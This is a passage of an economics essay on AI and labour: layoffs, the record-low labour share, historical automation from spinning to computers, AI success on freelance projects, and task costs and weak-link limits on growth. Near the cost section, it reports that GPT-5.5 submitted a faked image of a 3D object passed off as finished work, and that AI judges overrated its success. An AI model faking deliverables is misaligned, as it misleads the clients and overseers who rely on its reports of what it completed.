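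The findings are all correlations, though, and each has another plausible explanation. Investment in AI and layoffs blamed on AI would both have risen during an AI boom even if they had happened at different companies. A share price may stay flat after layoffs because investors expected them, or because they think the savings are small. Most importantly, struggling firms tend to have low productivity, unhappy staff and layoffs together. To show that layoffs caused the low productivity and unhappiness, researchers would need to compare similar firms before and after some of them made cuts. The article's original headline, *Layoffs tied to AI hurt worker productivity*, overstates this evidence.

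Glassdoor's figures suggest that layoffs are only part of why workers complain about AI. In 2026, 53% of comments about AI were negative, but only a quarter of the reviews that listed AI as a drawback of the job also mentioned layoffs, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). Negative reviews were most common (27.5%) at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they put it to use, compared with 7.2% at companies that did the reverse. Staff may be annoyed by tools that don't do what their managers promised.

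The general claim that insecure workers do worse work has better support. Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven, told Fortune (2026) that it is "dangerous" for business leaders to believe that fear makes people work harder. Fortune also reports that some chief executives link layoffs to AI because they expect this to push the remaining staff to adopt it. If Ma and De Witte are right, those executives are reducing the savings.

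### The labour share

If firms were keeping most of the savings from replacing workers, we would expect the labour share to fall. In the United States it is at a record low on two official measures, which are easy to confuse.

| | Labor Department measure | Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Businesses outside farming, with an estimate for the pay of the self-employed | The whole economy, including government, but only employees' pay and benefits |
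| Latest figure | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Record | Lowest since 1947 | On track for the first year below 50% since records began in 1929 |

The 52.8% figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and the 49.6% figure comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). They differ mostly because they count different things, so the gap does not mean that workers lost three points of national income over the summer. A falling labor share also does not mean that pay is falling.

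Most of the long-run decline in US workers' share of national income happened before generative AI. The Labor Department's measure of the share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). So at least nine of the 13 points lost since 1960 were lost before ChatGPT existed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites work by the economists Karabarbounis and Neiman that found labour shares falling around the world since the early 1980s.

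Older automation is one cause of the decline in labour's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that robots, specialised machinery and software explain about half of the differences between US industries in how their labour shares have changed since 1987. But a comparison between industries can't show exactly how much of the national decline automation explains.

The more recent fall has other explanations too. Workers' bargaining position has weakened since the pandemic, when employers were desperate for staff, and Phillips cites a JPMorgan economist who found that returns on capital shifted to a higher level around the same time. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the current record profits to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring after firms overhired. In the second quarter of 2026,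 output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%. Pay rose 2.6%, which Daco describes as flat or slightly down after inflation (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

American workers say that AI saves about 2.2% of their hours. By a rough calculation, the labour share would be about 1.2 points lower if employers had cut their wage bills by that much and kept all the money. The latest figure is about that far below its usual range since 2010. The true effect of time savings is probably smaller, because workers seem to keep some of the saved time.

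AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. The companies that sell chips and computing power employ few people relative to their profits, so the share falls as they grow. Data centres and servers wear out quickly, and the income that pays for replacing them counts towards capital's share. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms. If that is right, the labour share's record low reflects the growth of companies selling AI more than AI's effects on the firms that buy it.

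## What earlier waves of automation did

Firms have replaced workers with machines since the eighteenth century, and economists on every side of the AI debate use earlier cases to support their forecasts. The cases they cite most often are British textiles, electric power in factories, telephone exchanges, industrial robots and computers. These differ widely in how much output grew, who lost work, what new work appeared and how long wages took to rise.

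### Spinners and weavers

Before factories, spinning wool, cotton and flax at home was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women. By 1830, machines had raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs the new technology had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

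Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including replies from 1,563 parishes to a government inquiry in 1834. About a third of the parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported no work for them. Schneider also compared conditions in places that the farming writer Arthur Young described around 1770 with conditions there in 1834. More than 40% had spinning in Young's time, and women lacked regular work in only one. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. The replies are impressions rather than counts, and changes in farming may explain some of the decline. But several parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked about it.

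These machines were the opposite of "so-so" automation. In the task model, a large enough cost saving eventually raises wages even for people who lose some of their tasks. But spinners lost nearly all of their spinning work, and the mills needed few of them. The model's formulas are for small changes and do not cover a loss that large.

Hand-loom weavers gained at first, because cheap yarn increased demand for their work. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts their numbers at 37,000 in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then factories adopted the power loom. Weekly pay had fallen back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers were left by 1850.

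The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, barely covered its costs. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) estimates that it passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute after allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65. Factories could still make money with it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than hand weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let a weaver and an assistant run two looms at once.

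Weavers' high pay helped bring the power loom into use. Allen treats their earnings above a labourer's wage as a rent, and argues that without it, factories could not have profited from the power loom until inventors had made it much better. Power looms reached about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. The machine began as a low-productivity substitute for weavers and became highly productive, but weavers had already lost their high pay by 1830, when the looms ran at less than half their 1860 speed.

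### Engels' pause and the dispute over wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described an England in which industrialists grew rich while workers' living standards stood still. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that the best-known data largely support this account. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

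Crafts repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output. The table shows both sets of figures as annual percentage growth rates. "Living standards" means wages adjusted for the cost of what workers bought, and "wages against output prices" means wages adjusted for the prices of everything Britain produced.

| Period | Output per worker (Allen) | Living standards (Allen) | Output per worker (Crafts) | Living standards (Crafts) | Wages against output prices (Crafts) |
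|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 (Crafts: from 1770) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | – | – | – |

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology raised the demand for machines and buildings, so profits rose. Most saving came out of profits and rents, and it took decades to build up enough capital for the new methods. Once there was enough, wages rose in line with productivity. In the task model, this is the move from fixed to growing capital, which in Allen's account took until the middle of the nineteenth century.

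Crafts accepts that living standards lagged behind output, but finds a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and living standards by 27%. He also argues that most of the gap came from prices. Suppose workers make cloth and spend their wages on imported bread. Output per worker doubles, the price of cloth halves, and money wages and the price of bread stay the same. Workers' share of the value of output hasn't changed, but their wages buy no more bread than before. The gains go to people who buy cloth, including foreigners. Similarly, cotton goods became much cheaper in Britain, and the amount of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840.

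The two accounts disagree about who gained. In Allen's 2009 figures, labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while profits rose sharply. In Crafts's figures, labour's share rose from 56% to 60%, and profits grew at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Allen's later estimates, from tables of income by social class, put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, which supports Crafts.

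Historians also disagree about how much wages grew. For 1780 to 1840, estimates of the growth in living standards include 12% (Charles Feinstein), 18% (Allen's revision of Feinstein), 35% (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf) and 46.5% (Gregory Clark). Output per worker grew by about 38% on the newer data, more than three times as much as living standards on the lowest estimate but less than living standards on the highest. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, and Allen finds Clark's unconvincing.

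Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for rapid labour-saving technology, because overall productivity grew slowly. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830, and its contribution peaked at 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. His evidence on national averages is strong, but averages are a poor guide to what happened to spinners and weavers, whose losses lasted for decades whichever wage series is right.

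New work did appear, but mostly for people other than those displaced. The number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Mechanisation was gentler on workers in a later case, English bootmaking. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) summarises a study of the trade based on census records from 1851 to 1911. Machines eliminated 152,000 artisan jobs, and 144,000 new ones appeared. The trade shrank as young men stopped entering it, so few existing bootmakers lost their work. American payrolls show a similar pattern today in the jobs most exposed to AI.

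### Why factories gained late from electricity

Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and power stations were running in London and New York by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made factories more efficient. History News Network attributes this to the way factories had been built for steam. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the belts could reach them. When they replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, productivity barely improved.

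The gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread out on a single floor, with machines in the order the work required. They began to adopt this "unit drive" in the 1920s, when motors and electric lighting also passed the halfway point in their spread, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The paper quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam and water power.

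In an invented example, the owner of a sound steam-powered factory has already paid for the building, so each unit of output costs only $10 in running costs. A new electric factory could make the same unit for $11, with $7 in running costs and $4 for the building and machines. Anyone starting from nothing would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $14 a unit in total. The existing owner does better to wait until the old factory wears out or electric factories get cheaper.

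In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David attributed about half of the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors. That leaves roughly half to other causes, including new management methods and the assembly line. Their effects would be hard to separate from those of electricity because factories adopted them together.

Historians know more about the jobs electrification created than about those it destroyed. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, quotes Acemoglu and Johnson on the new work it created for engineers, managers, welders, machine operators and sales clerks. They think workers did not share widely in the gains until after the Second World War. But the Depression and two wars came between electrification and those shared gains, so the delay is weak evidence about how long electricity took to raise wages.

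The history of the electric motor only partly supports Gans's argument about AI. He argues that firms find it so hard to reorganise around AI that they will do it only where the gains are large, which would make "so-so" automation rare. Factory owners did wait for large gains before rebuilding, but many had already swapped an engine for a motor, which was cheap and gained them very little. A firm that replaces a few clerks with a chatbot and changes nothing else may be making the same kind of swap, except that it also puts people out of work.

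### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operators made up about 4% of the young, white, American-born women working in the United States. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades the telephone company AT&T replaced most local operators with equipment that let customers dial calls themselves. Cities switched at different times, often for reasons unrelated to their job markets. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to compare 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not.

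When a city switched to dial service, the number of young telephone operators immediately fell by 50–80%. About 40% of operators left each year, so many more women had started work as operators than held the job at any one time.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual telephone operators for ten years by matching census records with family trees that genealogists had put online. They needed the family trees because most women changed their names on marriage. Operators in cities that switched to dial service were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

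Younger women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate was 0.03 percentage points higher than expected, although the share working as operators had dropped by 0.66 points. The estimate for employment is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. That range just includes the possibility that other jobs replaced none of the lost operator jobs.

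The evidence on occupations is stronger. Among young women who worked, the operators' share fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and in secretarial work by 0.5. If all other occupations had grown in proportion to their size as operators disappeared, restaurant work would have gained only about 0.06 points and secretarial work about 0.2. Teenagers tended to go into restaurants, which paid less than the telephone company, and women in their early twenties into offices, which paid about the same. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in wages for young women, although they could have missed a change of up to 10%.

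Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed secretaries, such as medical practices, which began to hire stenographers. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain the new jobs. AT&T usually raised its charges when a city switched, citing the cost of the equipment, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Employment fell after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and the effects were worse in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men. New work therefore made up for the losses only where other employers were hiring women.

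The change was also slow. The first mechanical switches appeared in the 1890s, but AT&T's network was not fully on dial until 1978. In a separate paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the many other activities that had grown up around operators, and to equipment that paid for itself only in larger markets. Even a task as narrow as connecting calls was hard to automate until AT&T had reorganised the work around it.

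### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American local job markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the number of robots those industries later installed. To avoid mistaking local booms and slumps for the effects of robots, they predicted American adoption from adoption in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers, roughly what the United States added in that period, lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77% relative to other areas. After allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to people elsewhere, they put the national effects at about half as large, 0.2 points and 0.42%.

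Studies of other countries are more positive. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5% over the period. They found no significant fall in total employment, though less-skilled workers' share of it declined. In *German Robots* (2017), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that each robot eliminated two German manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. The whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from firms creating fewer jobs for young people, as in English bootmaking.

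Studies of single firms are even more positive. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and employed about 10% more people, while firms that did not buy robots lost jobs.

Firms that automated may have taken business from their rivals. Suppose two factories employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. Comparing the two would make robots appear to create jobs, even though the industry has lost ten. Restrepo makes this point about the whole literature on firms. The task model predicts that firms that automate will grow relative to others, so finding that they do does not show how automation affects the economy as a whole.

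Two studies of France found different effects on employment beyond the firms that automated. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that firms with robots grew at their competitors' expense and that employment fell overall. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020) studied automation of all kinds in manufacturing and found that employment rose in whole industries as well as in firms. The industry-level gain was significant only where firms faced foreign competition, so some of the jobs may have come from factories abroad, whose losses don't appear in French data.

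### Computers and the productivity puzzle

In 1987, Solow remarked that computers had not produced the expected productivity gains. David replied that electric motors had also been slow to raise productivity, and he returned to the comparison in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. For a while, events seemed to prove him right. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, reports that American labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994 and by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to computers and the industries that make them.

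The boom then ended, and productivity grew by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, Fernald (2014) found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that make or heavily use information technology. Output per hour was still about 13% higher by 2004 than it would have been at the earlier growth rate. If AI gives a similar boost, it will probably be a one-off rise spread over about a decade, after a long wait.

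Computers and other machines also took over a lot of clerical and factory work, and over the past 40 years wages have stagnated for Americans without a college degree. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised total factor productivity by only 3% between 1980 and 2016. That small gain may be consistent with the boom because much of what computers did was not automation. They gave engineers and scientists better tools, and computer manufacturing had some of the fastest productivity growth of any industry.

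### Routine jobs and recessions

Computers improved steadily, but routine jobs disappeared mainly during recessions. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans working as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and the like fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found that essentially all job losses in routine occupations happened in downturns.

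A likely reason is that reorganising disrupts production, so firms put it off until falling sales force them to cut staff, then buy software instead of rehiring when sales recover. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more in the cities that the 2008 recession hit hardest, and that the higher requirements lasted for years. The pattern does not prove that technology was the cause, since factories also cut jobs in recessions and moved work abroad in these years. But it fits the telephone case, in which young women's employment fell after the switch to mechanical dialling in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

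### How much of today's work is new

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the US government's lists of job titles to estimate how much new work had appeared. They found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. At a steady pace, new specialities would have replaced or added to about 1.2% of jobs a year.

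The figure depends on how finely the lists divide up work. Many new titles are specialised versions of old ones, so a medical stenographer counts as new work although taking notes for someone else is an old task. A new title may also replace an old one without adding any jobs. The changes over time may be more reliable than the total. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared mainly in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also found that technologies that replace workers have reduced the demand for labour more since 1980 than before, while technologies that help workers have not raised it any more than before. This finding supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that the balance has shifted against workers, and does not rely on inferring automation from the labour share.

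### Which cases fit low-productivity substitution

| Case | Output gain | Who lost work | New work | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textiles, 1770–1850 | Enormous in spinning, small for the whole economy before 1830 | Hand spinners, then hand-loom weavers | Some mill work; clerical and other lower-middle-class jobs | Living standards lagged behind output until about 1850 on the more pessimistic series |
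| Electric power, 1880–1930 | Little for 40 years, then rapid growth in manufacturing | Not well known | Engineering, office, machine and sales jobs | Widely shared gains only after 1945 |
| Telephone exchanges, 1920–1940 | Very small for customers | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | Secretarial and restaurant jobs | No measurable fall for later cohorts; lower-paid jobs for former operators |
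| Industrial robots, 1990–2007 | About 5% on labour productivity across 17 countries | Workers in exposed US areas; young entrants in Germany | Service jobs in Germany | Lower in exposed US areas by the end of the period |
| Computers, 1974–2015 | Small until 1995, large for ten years, then small | Clerks, secretaries and machine operators | Professional jobs and low-paid services | Stagnant for Americans without degrees |

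The automation of telephone exchanges comes closest to replacing workers without raising productivity much. It eliminated most operators' jobs, customers dialled for themselves and paid more for the service, and other industries gained almost nothing in productivity. AT&T presumably saved money, especially in big cities, where the cost of manual switching rose quickly as the network grew. But part of its gain came from moving work to customers, as with self-checkout. Young women who entered the workforce later mostly found other jobs, which suggests that "so-so" automation need not cause mass unemployment, though women already working as operators fared worse.

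The first power looms fit this pattern too, but only for a couple of decades, and spinning machines do not. Early electric motors produced small gains without displacing many people, which is closer to slow change. Robots are harder to classify because a 5% productivity gain is well above "so-so", but the American estimates show workers in exposed areas worse off. For computers, the answer is different for the late 1990s than for the years before and after.

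The effects researchers find also depend on which groups they study. Existing operators did badly, but later cohorts did not. Spanish firms that bought robots hired more people, while firms that didn't buy them lost jobs. A study of AI that follows only one such group could find that the technology hurts workers or that it doesn't, depending on the group.

The choice of dates matters as much. On Crafts's figures, the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in living standards since 1770 was 4 percentage points in 1820, 17 in 1840 and 5 in 1850. Weavers' pay peaked in 1805, two years after Horrocks patented his power loom, so anyone measuring the power loom's effect on weavers then would have found no harm.

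## Whether more capable AI changes the answer

Most of the studies described so far measured AI tools from 2023 to 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. In METR's trials, AI went from slowing programmers down by 19% to probably speeding them up within a year. If AI can finish more of the work at a much lower cost, replacing a worker might save a firm most of the cost of employing them instead of a small part of it. How far this would raise output and wages depends on the work that AI still cannot do.

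### Paid projects that AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, is the best measure of whether AI can replace a worker outright. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same instructions and files that a professional had worked from. Three people then compared each result with the professional's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200 and the average $633.

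In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of its other attempts were incomplete, such as an eight-second video that should have been eight minutes long, and some files would not open. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while three other recent models scored between 18% and 21%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

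Some of the improvement came from how people set up the agents. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Firms can use the same setup, so this is still a gain in what AI can do for them.

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to a client, working in a team or doing physical work, so 41.3% is not the share of all jobs that AI could do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on work closer to ordinary office work, using tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A draft of that quality may save a colleague time, but someone still has to finish it.

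### What a finished project costs

AI prices are falling quickly on some measures and hardly at all on others. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Tabarrok (2026) cites an example from the same research in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, where the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science exam fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026.

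*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so the number of tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) used per task has risen faster than the price per token has fallen. Buyers also keep moving to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of quality falls 71% a year, while the average price buyers pay per token falls only 17%. AI is therefore becoming very cheap for work it could already do last year, but not for work that only the newest models can do.

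Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million new tokens it reads, $0.20 per million stored tokens it rereads, and $40 per million tokens it writes. An agent that reads 2 million new tokens, rereads 50 million stored ones and writes half a million would cost $46 to run. Someone then has to check the result. This took the index's evaluators 11.4 minutes on average, which would cost about $10 at $50 an hour.

A firm that tries AI on every project also pays for the failures, so its cost per accepted project is the cost of running the AI once and checking the result, divided by the success rate. The next table compares this with a freelancer's $200 fee, for runs that cost $50 and $5.

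| Success rate | Cost per accepted project, $50 runs | Cost per accepted project, $5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $2,400 | $600 |
| 16.1% (July 2026) | $373 | $93 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $145 | $36 |

With $50 runs, using AI went from a large loss to a modest saving of 27% in 13 months. With $5 runs, the saving is 82%, just past the point where automation would raise the total wage bill even with capital fixed. Better and cheaper models can therefore move the same replacement out of the range where productivity gains are small.

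The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If checking takes an hour instead of 11 minutes, each accepted project costs $242 and the firm loses money. An hour may well be realistic, because the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with, and a client would not. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project. At that price and the November success rate, AI would cost $387 per accepted project, which is more than the median freelancer but less than the average one. The projects that the best agent completed in 2025 were also worth less than half the average. But a firm that could tell in advance which projects AI would get right would pay only $60 for each.

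Firms cannot yet save much by letting AI check AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the index, tried this in July, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the success rate that human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of a 3D object. An evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself.

### Why new automation starts with small savings

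Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why the newest automation tends to save little. If machines improve gradually, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would, by at least 3 percentage points a year across the American industries they studied.

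At that rate, a machine that starts out costing the same as a worker is about a quarter cheaper after ten years. If the price of AI of a given quality keeps falling by 71% a year, the AI part of the cost would fall by a quarter in three months. Firms would always have some newly automated tasks where replacing workers raised productivity little, but each task would pass through that stage quickly unless the cost of checking the AI's work kept the total high. A sudden jump in ability could skip the stage, because AI might already be far cheaper than people by the time it could do the work.

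Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. The estimate is rough, because they relied on ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks that firms automated each year.

### The tasks that AI cannot do

The same model gives the main reason not to expect very large gains. Production needs many different tasks, and firms cannot easily make up for a shortage of one with more of another. The scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, therefore limit output no matter how cheap the others become.

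Suppose each report a firm produces takes an hour to write and an hour to check. The firm pays its 100 staff equally, so writing is half of the cost. With 50 people writing and 50 checking, it produces 50 reports an hour. If AI takes over the writing for free and the writers move to checking, output doubles to 100 reports an hour. It cannot rise further, however good AI gets at writing, because a person still has to spend an hour checking each report.

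If a share F of the work, measured by cost, becomes free and the rest must still be done in fixed proportion to output, output can grow to at most 1/(1 − F) times its old level. That limit is 2 times when F is 50%, 5 times when it is 80% and 10 times when it is 90%. Making a task free when it accounts for 2% of costs can raise output by only about 2%. If AI does half the work, making that half ten times cheaper already raises output to 1.8 times its old level, so further price cuts add little compared with extending AI to more tasks.

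Fixed proportions are the extreme case. With the limited substitution between kinds of work that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software (an elasticity of 0.25), the limit in the example rises from 2 to about 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 4. The simple task model, which gives each task a fixed share of spending, has no limit. For small savings, the simple model and fixed proportions give nearly the same result. Automating 5% of tasks at a 15% saving adds about 0.8% to output in both cases. At a 90% saving, the gain is 11.5% in the simple model and 4.7% with fixed proportions.

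Computers are the main historical evidence for weak links. An ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times as productive (Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculations to do. The comparison is less convincing for AI, which can make some of those decisions.

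Physical work is likely to remain a weak link for longer. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that language models or robots could do, at least in some settings, tasks that take up about 80% of American working time. Robots account for up to 34 points of that, but they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models alone could reach at least 46% of working time. If they did all of that work for free and output still required the remaining work in fixed proportion, output could grow to about 1.9 times its present level. That gain would be far larger than Acemoglu's forecast, but it is an upper limit that assumes AI finishes every task it can help with.

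### How fast the remaining gaps are closing

The weak-link argument loses force if AI soon learns to do the missing tasks. AI companies use their own models in research, so AI may learn these tasks faster than it would have before. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

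METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, saying that it could help competitors.

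Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This counts against the strictest version of the weak-link argument, but only in one industry, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily.

Another sign is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work and the rest had to grow in proportion, faster coding alone could at most have doubled the amount of code they produced. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that AI has more than doubled researchers' output. That holds only if the new code is as useful and concise as the old, and other METR staff disagree with it. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers' lines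 of code grew far more than their finished software, so much of the extra code may be worth little.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates slowly even though AI speeds up research. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, objects that automation happens too late even in this faster scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Historical data cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of tasks.

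### Why larger savings do not settle what happens to wages

Workers can benefit greatly under the weak-link calculation. If all 100 people in the example can check reports and AI costs nothing, they produce twice as much, and their average pay could double. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about computers, which can raise the wages of people who do tasks that computers cannot.

However, pay depends on what the displaced writers can do next, how much customers buy and whether AI also learns to check. Suppose everyone in the example earns $30 an hour and a report sells for $60. AI now writes for free in all four cases below.

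| What else happens | Reports per hour | People employed | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers can check, and customers buy twice as many reports at $60 | 100 | 100 | Up to $60 |
| Writers can check, but customers buy twice as many only at $30 | 100 | 100 | $30 |
| Writers cannot check | 50 | 50 | Up to $60 for checkers, nothing for writers |
| AI also learns to check, for $10 a report | No longer limited by staff | Only those who accept lower pay | At most $10 |

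In the third case, a machine that costs nothing replaces half of the staff, and the firm produces no more than before. So even a perfect tool can replace workers without raising output, at least until the writers find other work. In the fourth case, output can grow enormously while the price of AI limits pay, as in Restrepo's model of an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Checkers' pay might therefore rise for some years while they are scarce, then fall once they are not.

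The higher figures also assume that firms compete for staff and that AI is cheap to buy. If only one company sold the writing tool, it could charge almost as much as the writers used to earn and keep the gain for itself.

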